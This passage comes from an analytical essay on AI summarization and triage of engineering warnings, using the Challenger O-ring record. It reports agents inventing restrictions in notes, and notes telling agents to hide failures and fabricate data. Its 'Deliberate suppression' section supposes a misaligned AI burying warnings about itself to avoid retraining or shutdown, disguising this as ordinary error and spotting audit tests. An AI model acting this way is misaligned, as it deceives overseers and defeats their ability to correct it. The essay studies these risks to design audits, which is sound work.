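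In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested a process closer to how engineers hand over work. He wrote briefs, each containing twelve invented facts, on topics such as software migration and incident response, and had a model pass each brief along six times. At each step the model saw only the previous message and had to reissue the complete brief. Another run of a strong model then answered twelve questions from the message alone.

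When a strong model passed the messages along, at least 97.3 percent of the answers were still correct after six steps, compared with 61 to 82 percent for a very small model, depending on the format. This is good evidence that AI messages don't always degrade as they are passed along, although Zeng worked alone and tested one model of each kind.

Zeng's models were instructed to pass on everything, however, while a summarizer has to leave things out. He mentions another experiment in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages, and he attributes the difference from his own results to those stages changing the content. The shuttle reviews also changed the content, because each level had to fit more subjects into a similar amount of time.

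Most of the small loss in the strong model's chains came at the first step, when the model converted the original into a new format. Belem and colleagues similarly found that most changes in the certainty of scientific findings came with the first rewrite. But in radiology sentences, the changes kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. The earlier calculation assumed that every level drops an equal share, but with a good model the first summary may matter more than all the later ones.

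Zeng also replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the format. An accurate relay preserves errors as well as facts. The outdated claim that the secondary O-ring was redundant survived in much the same way in the February 1985 briefings.

### The engineer who disagrees

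Research on public consultations gives some idea of what happens to dissent in AI summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, then had 18 models summarize them. The models systematically underrepresented minority views.

To score the summaries, the researchers trained a separate, smaller model on 3,600 sets of human ratings and tested it on another 900. Its scores correlated with human judgments at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The smaller model's scores are imperfect, but the gap is a reason not to ask an ordinary chatbot whether a summary has treated everyone fairly.

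Newer and larger models may do better with more guidance. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a method in which the model first works out how common each opinion is. This can help larger models cover minority opinions better, but it is less reliable in small ones.

In an engineering dispute, the number of people on each side is weak evidence of who is right. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson were two of the 34 people on the teleconference before Challenger's launch, but Boisjoly had inspected the blackened grease himself. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to its number of supporters would have treated his evidence as one opinion among many.

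*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that models may also underrepresent politicians because of when they speak in a debate. On the Thiokol call, the engineers objected early, and at the end the company recommended launching. Nobody spoke up when Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, so a summary based on the closing minutes would have reported a consensus.

Even a perfect summary of the call would have missed the engineers' last protests, because Thiokol had muted its line. A model can only report dissent that somebody has recorded and given to it.

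### Approval without reasons

March and Simon used "uncertainty absorption" to mean passing on conclusions without the evidence for them. AI agents do an unusual form of this when they write notes for themselves. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* reports that these notes often state which actions are approved, which need approval and what the agent must leave alone. The next agent has lost most of the history, so it may follow a rule invented in the notes as if a person had set it.

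The paper describes a case reported by OpenAI in which an agent obeyed restrictions its predecessor had made up. OpenAI also found notes containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data without disclosing it. It flagged such instructions in 2.15 percent of one model's summaries and 0.27 percent of another's, and said better grading during training had lowered the rate. The summaries came from training runs, so these rates do not show how often the problem occurs in products.

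Readers of shuttle program reports could not check a phrase such as "acceptable risk" without the analysis behind it. An approval invented by an AI summarizer is worse, because no analysis exists.

Most experiments do not directly test AI summaries in a chain of engineering reports. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) points out that models in earlier studies mostly passed on information they had received or steps they had taken, and compressed this material only once. Engineers also have to pass on conclusions they worked out from incomplete evidence, and the next level summarizes those conclusions without seeing the evidence.

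### Shortening the 51-C briefing

The flight that returned with blow-by in January 1985 shows how a summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. The following is an illustration, not an experiment, and no model wrote either version. The longer one combines Thiokol's findings with NASA's own records from the time:

> Flight 51-C launched with its O-rings at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, and erosion reached 0.038 inch. NASA has not counted on the secondary ring as a backup since 1982. Thiokol believes that the cold made this blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch missing held a seal. Thiokol considers the condition undesirable but acceptable.

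A busy presenter, or a model asked for three sentences, might reduce it to this:

> Two field joints on flight 51-C had O-ring erosion of up to 0.038 inch. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch missing held a seal. Thiokol considers the condition acceptable.

Each sentence in the short version is true, but a Level I reader could draw several wrong conclusions from it:

| Fact missing from the short version | What the reader might assume |
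|---|---|
| This was the coldest flight so far | The weather had nothing to do with the damage |
| Hot gas got past the primary rings | The rings eroded but sealed |
| There was no verified backup | The secondary ring would hold if the primary failed |
| The next flight could behave the same way | The damage was unlikely to recur |

The laboratory result makes the omissions worse. The test ring had sealed, but the rings on 51-C had let gas past. If a summary leaves out this blow-by, comparing 0.095 inch with 0.038 inch of erosion misleadingly suggests a safety margin of two and a half, even though both numbers are accurate.

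Two common measures come out very differently here. Precision is the share of statements in a summary that the source supports, and recall is the share of needed facts that the summary keeps:

precision = 3 / 3 = 100 percent,

recall = 0 / 4 = 0 percent.

This summary would get a perfect score on a test that checks only for unsupported statements. To find the problem, someone has to decide beforehand which facts the reader needs.

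The real Level I entry mentioned the blow-by but gave "redundancy" as a reason for accepting it. Thiokol's charts had also described the secondary ring as redundant, so even a faithful AI summary of those charts alone would have repeated the mistake. To avoid it, the model would also have needed the 1982 Critical Items List and would have had to report that the list conflicted with the charts.

The choice of four facts benefits from hindsight, since the charts contained many others and nobody knew in February 1985 which would matter most. But Thiokol had singled out the cold and the possibility of recurrence in its conclusions, so a careful summarizer could have kept both without foreseeing the accident.

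### What a model could do better

Miller did not want to back his superiors into a corner, and Brian Russell proposed closing the O-ring problem because someone asked him to. A language model summarizing their reports, with no promotion or contract to lose, would have had no such personal reason to soften them.

An AI summarizer could still soften warnings for other reasons. If Peters is right that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones, a model may have learned to sound confident. A manager can also tell a model to keep the O-rings off the charts, or to leave out anything the lower board has already accepted. The pressure that once acted on the engineer would then act on whoever writes the instructions, but those instructions would at least be in writing, where an investigator could read them.

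Better instructions can also preserve details. In Zeng's experiment, telling the strong model to convey every fact and copy numbers, names and codes exactly produced perfect scores after six steps. With the small model, a form with fixed headings for people, quantities, constraints and prohibitions lost 4.7 percentage points after the first step, while free prose lost 21.8. An engineering organization could require headings for temperature, untested assumptions and unresolved objections, since an empty heading would be easier to notice than an omission in prose.

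Software can also link each statement in a summary to its source passage. With such links, a Level I official could have gone from "acceptable risk" straight to Thiokol's chart about the cold. Somebody would still have to check that the linked passage supports the statement. The actual entry on 51-C, for example, cited the review for flight 41-C, which did not cover the new kind of damage. Links also would not help with facts the summary omits.

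The simplest way to preserve dissent in a summary is to copy it word for word. An exact quotation keeps the original's degree of certainty, and an ordinary program can check that it matches the source. Thiokol's first recommendation, not to launch with O-rings below 53°F, was short enough to fit in even the briefest report to Arnold Aldrich. A model could easily attach every written objection in full and let the official decide how much to read, though busy officials might not read the attachments.

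Belem and colleagues suggest another safeguard, in which a second model compares each rewrite with its source and rejects any that changes the certainty. Their own judging model did better than a typical person, but its correlation with the human consensus was only 0.47, so it would miss some changes in certainty and reject some harmless rewrites.

### Why Challenger makes a poor test

If a summarizer were tested on Thiokol's charts from 1985 and kept the warning about cold, the result would prove little. Any large model's training text almost certainly includes many accounts of the accident, so the model could emphasize temperature because later writers did. Removing the names would not help much, since a booster with two O-rings in each field joint is easy to recognize.

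A bad result would be more informative than a good one. If a model left the cold out of its summary even after training on accounts of the Challenger disaster, it would be hard to trust with a warning about a part that has not yet failed.

In other fields, researchers have tried to avoid testing models on material from their training data. Mohamed and colleagues chose news articles from 2024 to make such overlap less likely, and Zeng used invented facts. The effect of familiarity on summaries is less clear. Belem and colleagues wondered whether models distorted scientific claims more than radiology findings because similar claims had appeared in their training data. But they found no meaningful link between a model's beliefs about a claim and the direction in which its summary changed the claim.

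A fairer test would use engineering reports that have never been public. Before seeing any summary, engineers would list the facts a decision-maker needs. Someone else would then try to answer questions about those facts from the summary alone, as in Zeng's experiment. The reports should include problems that turned out to be harmless, so that a model couldn't get the best score by making every report sound like a disaster.

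## AI ranking and closing of engineering warnings

Unlike a summary, which determines how much of a report its reader sees, a ranking can determine whether anyone reads the report at all. An organization with thousands of problem reports a year cannot give each one to an expert. It may use a model to score them and send the highest-scoring ones to engineers. The rest may stay in a queue, be merged with older tickets or be closed.

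Such a prioritizer is often a classifier. Developers collect old reports, attach a label such as "urgent" or "routine" to each, and adjust the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. For a new report *x*, the model then estimates

score(*x*) ≈ P(label = urgent | *x*),

the probability that a report with this content would have received the urgent label. Software sorts the reports by score, and a cutoff decides which ones an engineer sees. A general-purpose language model can also score reports by following written instructions, without this training.

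### What past decisions teach a model

The disposition is the easiest label to get, because every closed report has one. But a model trained on dispositions predicts what managers would do with a report. Its predictions are a good guide to the danger only if the managers judged the danger correctly.

Before the Challenger disaster, 12 shuttle flights returned with erosion or blow-by in a field or nozzle joint, and NASA kept flying after each one. If a model were trained to rank engineering warnings by whether the damage had grounded the shuttle, the label for all 12 flights would be "no". More careful training would only make the model better at reproducing NASA's decisions to keep flying.

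Using flight outcomes as labels would not have helped either. All 24 previous flights had returned safely, so a model would have found no example of O-ring damage leading to a disaster. A more useful label would have recorded whether the hardware behaved as its designers intended, which would have counted every burned ring as a failure.

The same problem would arise with foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how past decisions made foam loss a "turnaround" problem. A model trained on those decisions would send the next foam report to the people who repaired tiles.

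A model that ranks warnings can also produce records that seem to confirm its rankings. If nobody opens a low-ranked report, nobody acts on it, and the system may record it as unimportant. The next version of the model is then trained on that record. To break this loop, engineers could label a random sample of reports before seeing the model's score or how each report was handled before. They would need to compare the damage with a written design requirement, since even Roger Boisjoly had come to accept O-ring damage within the range of past flights.

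### A rule that flags only new records

A very simple prioritizer can use the "experience base" by sending an alert when erosion is deeper than on any earlier flight. It treats the two kinds of joint separately, and the first erosion in each kind also triggers an alert. These are the greatest depths, in inches, in the Rogers Commission's appendix on the readiness reviews for all the flights with erosion.

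| Flight | Field joints | Nozzle joints | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | 0.053 | None | Field |
| 41-B | 0.040 | 0.039 | Nozzle |
| 41-C | None | 0.034 | No |
| 41-D | 0.028 | 0.046 | Nozzle |
| 51-C | 0.038 | None | No |
| 51-D | None | 0.068 | Nozzle |
| 51-B | None | 0.171 | Nozzle |
| 51-G | None | 0.023 | No |
| 51-I | None | 0.064 | No |
| 61-A | None | 0.075 | No |
| 61-B | None | 0.039 | No |
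| 61-C | 0.004 | 0.011 | No |

The rule gives one alert for the field joints, after the second shuttle flight, and four for the nozzle joints, the last after 51-B, nine months before Challenger was lost. Each alert raises the threshold for the next, so after 51-B a nozzle ring could lose 0.170 inch without triggering the rule.

Records become rarer even if the danger stays the same. Suppose the depth of erosion varied at random from flight to flight, with no trend. The chance that the *k*th eroded flight sets a record would be 1/*k*, because the deepest of *k* values is equally likely to fall in any position. The expected number of records in *n* flights is then

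1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

The ten flights with nozzle erosion would be expected to set about 2.9 records, and the eleventh would have only a 9 percent chance of setting another. A manager could easily mistake the falling number of alerts for progress.

The rule also gives no alert for 51-C, when hot gas got past the primary rings in four joints on the coldest flight so far. The field-joint erosion was shallower than on STS-2, and the nozzle rings had not eroded. But the longest eroded stretch on a field-joint ring was 12.5 inches on 51-C, compared with 3 inches on both 41-B and 41-D.

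NASA's later "out-of-family" label has the same weakness, because the Columbia Accident Investigation Board defined it partly by the expected range "for a given parameter". Flight 51-C was in-family by depth of erosion but not by temperature.

The Rogers Commission had already found that following up only anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier flights had allowed major problems to disappear from the reporting system.

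An alert for each new record-low temperature would have worked better. After the first flight, it would have flagged 41-B at 57°F, then 51-C at 53°F, and then Challenger. The Challenger alert could have come before launch, based on the weather forecast, whereas erosion can't be measured until the boosters come back. However, Thiokol's engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights by then, so someone would first have had to decide that temperature belonged in the database.

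### What the whole flight history could show

Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, thought the center had the data to notice the growing problem. In *The Silent Safety Program*, another chapter of the Rogers Commission's report, he says that once someone assembles the data, it "just jumps off the page at you".

A committee of the National Research Council later carried out such an analysis. Its report, *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), includes an appendix, *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, with a statistical model of field-joint erosion. It has the same form as Simonoff's equation for ring damage and temperature *t*, but *p* is now the chance of erosion alone, and *s* adds the leak-check pressure in psi:

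ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = 7.8 − 0.17 *t* + 0.0024 *s*.

At 200 psi and 31°F this gives a 95 percent chance per ring, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 50 to 100 percent.

The committee then estimated what erosion could lead to. Among eroded primary rings in both kinds of joint, about 29 percent had also let gas past. When that happened, the secondary ring had eroded in two cases out of seven. Multiplying these figures by the chance of primary erosion gives

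0.95 × 0.292 × 0.286 ≈ 0.079

as the chance, for each field joint, that hot gas would burn the secondary ring. Nobody could calculate how often a burned secondary ring would fail, because none had failed before Challenger. If it failed a quarter of the time, the committee put the chance of losing at least one of the six joints between 1 and 12 percent.

That is a wide range, but even 1 percent would have justified moving the O-rings to the top of a list. The forecast still relied on an "enormous extrapolation", as Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) called it in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*. A prioritizer should therefore report both a score and how far the conditions lie outside those of earlier flights.

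The model also shows how an analysis can miss a cause. It showed no statistically significant effect of leak-check pressure on field-joint erosion, although engineers knew that the higher pressure blew holes in the putty. The committee called this result curious, but with so few eroded rings, the data could not rule out an effect. *The Silent Safety Program* lists several other changes made around the same time, including a new putty, more reuse of motor cases and an end to O-ring inspections at Kennedy. A model could have flagged a problem without identifying which change caused it.

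### Ranking by label

Organizations often route reports by severity label because this is quick. In May 1987, NASA showed the National Research Council's committee a plan for ranking the shuttle's critical items. For each item, an analyst would use words such as "likely" and "unlikely" to rate the chance of a failure and the chance that the failure would lead to the worst result.

The committee objected that engineers could mean very different things by the same word. It gave an example with two possible failures. One is likely to happen but unlikely to be disastrous, and the other is unlikely to happen but likely to be disastrous. Words alone cannot rank them, but numbers can:

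0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000005.

With these values, the likely failure is 20 times as dangerous.

Criticality ratings can produce the wrong order too. In another of the committee's invented examples, a part rated 1, with no backup, fails once in 1,000 missions, and one failure in 100 destroys the vehicle. A part rated 1R fails once in 100 missions. Its backup is unavailable 1 percent of the time and fails 5 percent of the time when it is available, and losing both always destroys the vehicle. The risks per mission are

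Criticality 1: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

Criticality 1R: 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.000595.

The part with the milder rating is about 60 times as dangerous as the other, so a system that sent only Criticality 1 reports to senior engineers would hold back the more important report.

The label can also be wrong. Bunn called the outdated 1R rating on the joint's problem reports "a sheer quality escape", meaning a lapse in quality control. A model trained on those reports would learn the outdated rating as correct. Before training, developers could use software without AI to check the rating on every report against the current Critical Items List, since this is an exact comparison of two fields.

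### How well models grade reports

Researchers have tested models on reports from hospitals and software projects, where labeled examples are easier to get than in spaceflight. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) describes models trained on incident reports from radiation oncology clinics. On a carefully selected set, the models detected high-severity reports about as well as people did. This is encouraging, but ordinary reports may be less clearly written than the selected ones.

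*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) compared ways of sorting patients' questions by urgency. The four leading language-model setups never placed a case two or more levels too low, while conventional models trained on labeled examples did so in 27 to 31 percent of cases. The paper cautions that finding no such errors in one sample does not guarantee safety in use.

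An error of one urgency level can also be dangerous. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) tested models on cases from Nigerian primary care, with separate categories for immediate and same-day hospital referral. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, put 77 of 100 emergencies in the same-day category. A lenient score that counted any referral as safe made its performance look perfect, though such a delay could kill someone with bacterial meningitis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often treated cases as more urgent than they were, and too many false emergencies can cause a real one to be missed.

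Of these tests, the closest to engineering used bug reports for Eclipse, a set of programming tools. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) found that Llama 3, after extra training for the task, missed 64 percent of the reports labeled Critical. Qwen 2.5, another language model, missed 31 percent, and CodeBERT, an older model for computer code, missed 53 percent. The paper concluded that none of the models should route reports without a person checking the result.

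Most missed reports landed only one level down, in the Major category. A team could therefore read everything that a model rated Major or higher:

| Model | Critical reports caught | Share of all reports to read |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 95 percent | About 74 percent |
| CodeBERT | 84 percent | About 62 percent |

The reading load is based on the usual mix of reports, in which Major ones are common. A team using Llama 3 on 200 reports a week would still have to read about 148 of them and would miss one Critical report in 20. Stronger models are now available, and they may do well enough to save more time.

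*PSEBench* (2026) notes that earlier research on patient-safety reports mostly sorted them by features such as type, severity or cause. Triage may also require recognizing that a fact is missing and declining to answer, which even a good severity score doesn't do. For example, if a booster report was written before anyone had inspected the O-rings, any severity score would be a guess, so the report should go back with a request for the inspection.

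### Closing and merging tickets

Software can be set to close tickets after a period of inactivity. This treats age as evidence that a problem has gone away. Marshall did something similar in December 1985, when it pressed Thiokol to clear old problems, including the O-ring erosion.

Engineers normally had to verify a correction before closing a problem. Brian Russell of Thiokol gave the example of a loose bolt on a recovered booster, which led engineers to change their procedures. Software could follow the same rule by keeping a ticket open until someone attaches proof of a correction. A team that wanted a shorter list could move old problems to a separate page without changing their status.

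Human sign-off would add some protection, but only if the person signing had time to read the record and no launch date to meet. Tickets would also have to stay open until someone explicitly answered, unlike the O-ring entries, which were closed without a reply from Lawrence Wear.

Merging duplicates causes different problems. A program may combine two reports if their wording is similar enough. Two reports about O-ring erosion would share most of their words, even if only one mentioned cold weather and soot behind the ring.

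Marshall's staff combined such cases by hand. They added the damage from 51-C to a record they had opened a year earlier for 41-B. That record was titled as a problem with a charred primary O-ring. In it, they noted that the new burns were "as bad or worse than previously experienced". Someone who read only the titles would have seen an old problem and no sign that hot gas had passed the rings in two field joints.

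Keeping separate records can hide a warning. According to one Marshall document, the launch constraint of July 1985 applied to all O-ring anomalies, but it appeared only in the nozzle joint's record. With a single record, the constraint would have covered the field joints too. But that record would also have listed the 0.171-inch nozzle erosion alongside the field-joint erosion, which was at most 0.053 inch, and made the field-joint damage look minor.

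Linking the reports would avoid most of this. Each flight would keep its own record, and a constraint on one joint would appear on every related record. The list could also show how many reports there were about the same part, since a growing number of duplicates is also a warning.

### Readers who stop at the label

People can rely on a label without reading the record behind it. Thiokol officials testified that they had not known about the 1985 launch constraint, yet the company's letters cited the number of the record that stated it. They may have copied the number without reading the entry. Russell said he had not realized that this problem, unlike earlier erosion and blow-by, had a formal constraint.

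Jesse Moore, who chaired the Level I reviews, had less chance to check. He recalled leaving the July 1985 review with the erosion problem "closed by the project" and believing that a higher leak-check pressure would minimize or eliminate it. *The Silent Safety Program* points out that crews had already used this pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded. But two of those joints flew on 51-G, and workers had still not taken its nozzles apart a week before the review, so the project may not have known that all four had eroded.

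A ranked list makes this kind of reliance easier because the reader sees the order without the reasons for it and may never see the reports at the bottom. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily "automation bias." *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* recommends using its models for a second opinion instead of as a gate. An engineer could grade a report before looking at the model's score, then take a closer look if the two disagree. This would keep the model from influencing the engineer's first judgment, but it would save no reading time, so an organization might reserve it for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle.

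### Three checks that fail together

An organization may try to make up for missed warnings by adding more checks. If three independent channels each catch 80 percent of serious warnings, the chance that at least one catches a given warning is

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 percent.

If all three use the same model and always miss the same reports, together they still catch only 80 percent. Most real systems would fall somewhere in between. Suppose the channels give the same result on a share *c* of the reports and act independently on the rest. The chance that all three miss a warning is

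0.2*c* + 0.008(1 − *c*).

In this simple model, *c* is also the correlation between any two channels' misses. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model on forecasting questions. At that correlation, the three channels would catch about 86 percent of the warnings, much closer to 80 than to 99.

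The paper also expresses the correlation as a number of independent forecasters. For *N* agents with an average error correlation *ρ*, its figures fit the standard formula

effective number = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In the experiment, ten copies of an agent trading together answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly, no better than the 70.2 percent for one agent working alone.

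Buying models from different companies may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests similar training data and use of human feedback may be responsible. But its measure subtracts the actual outcome from each forecast, which makes errors look related even when the methods are not. For example, two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

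Questions on which models can choose the same wrong answer provide better evidence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. It warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

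*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a theory by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in which a common scoring rule seems best to each decision-maker but makes them all fail on the same cases. Noisier, independent judges can sometimes produce a better result overall. If each level of an engineering organization used the same model to screen reports, a warning rejected at one level would probably be rejected at the next too.

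NASA had this problem with human staff. The Columbia board called the Johnson safety official who held four roles "a single point of failure". His work appeared as several checks on an organization chart, but one mistake of his could pass through all of them. In March 2001, NASA's inspector general had warned about overlapping safety jobs at Johnson.

Checks are more likely to be independent if they work in different ways. A language model could rank the text of reports, a fixed rule could flag any launch condition outside the tested range, and an engineer could read a random selection without seeing the scores. The organization should test all three on the same reports and count how often they miss the same warning.

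### Deliberate suppression

All the failures described so far can happen without anyone trying to hide a warning. The Rogers Commission wrote that Moore "was not being intentionally deceived" but "was obviously misled". A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might hide a warning on purpose. It could have a reason to if the warning described a fault in the system itself and might lead people to retrain it or shut it down.

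Ordinary errors could hide such behavior. Suppose a model normally misses 20 percent of serious warnings. Out of 200, it would miss about 40, and chance would often move that number up or down by about six. If it also hid five reports on purpose, the total of about 45 would look normal. Each hidden report would look like an ordinary mistake, and the model could give a plausible reason for scoring it low.

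The missed reports might still show a pattern in their subjects. Suppose ten of the 200 warnings were about the AI system, and the model missed seven of them. With an ordinary error rate of 20 percent, it would miss seven or more only about once in 1,200 tries. But an investigator would have to think to check that group, and someone who checked hundreds of groups would sometimes find a suspicious one by chance. Reports about the AI system might also be harder to grade for innocent reasons.

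Two cases give some evidence that models can work against the people using their output, but neither involved a model that ranked safety reports and buried warnings to protect itself. In the prediction-market experiment, researchers told some agents to bet against the truth, and their errors correlated at −0.33 with those of the honest agents. An investigator could notice such a difference, but a system trying to avoid detection could choose to bury reports that honest models also tend to miss. OpenAI found agents' notes with instructions to hide failures, which is closer to suppression because no person had asked for those instructions.

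Auditing discarded reports could reveal both kinds of loss, whatever the cause. People would draw a random sample of low-ranked, merged and closed reports and read them in full. If 1 percent of the discarded reports contained serious warnings, a sample of 300 would include at least one with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The sample has to be chosen by a process the model cannot influence, from a log it cannot change. Auditors could also add invented warnings to test the system, although a capable model might recognize them as tests and rank them correctly.

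Random audits are good for estimating how often a system fails, but poor at finding one particular report. If 5,000 discarded reports included a single decisive warning, a sample of 300 would have a 6 percent chance of including it. Engineers would therefore have to read every report about parts whose failure could kill a crew, regardless of its score. That would still have been a lot of reading, because the shuttle had more than 4,000 items rated Criticality 1 or 1R.
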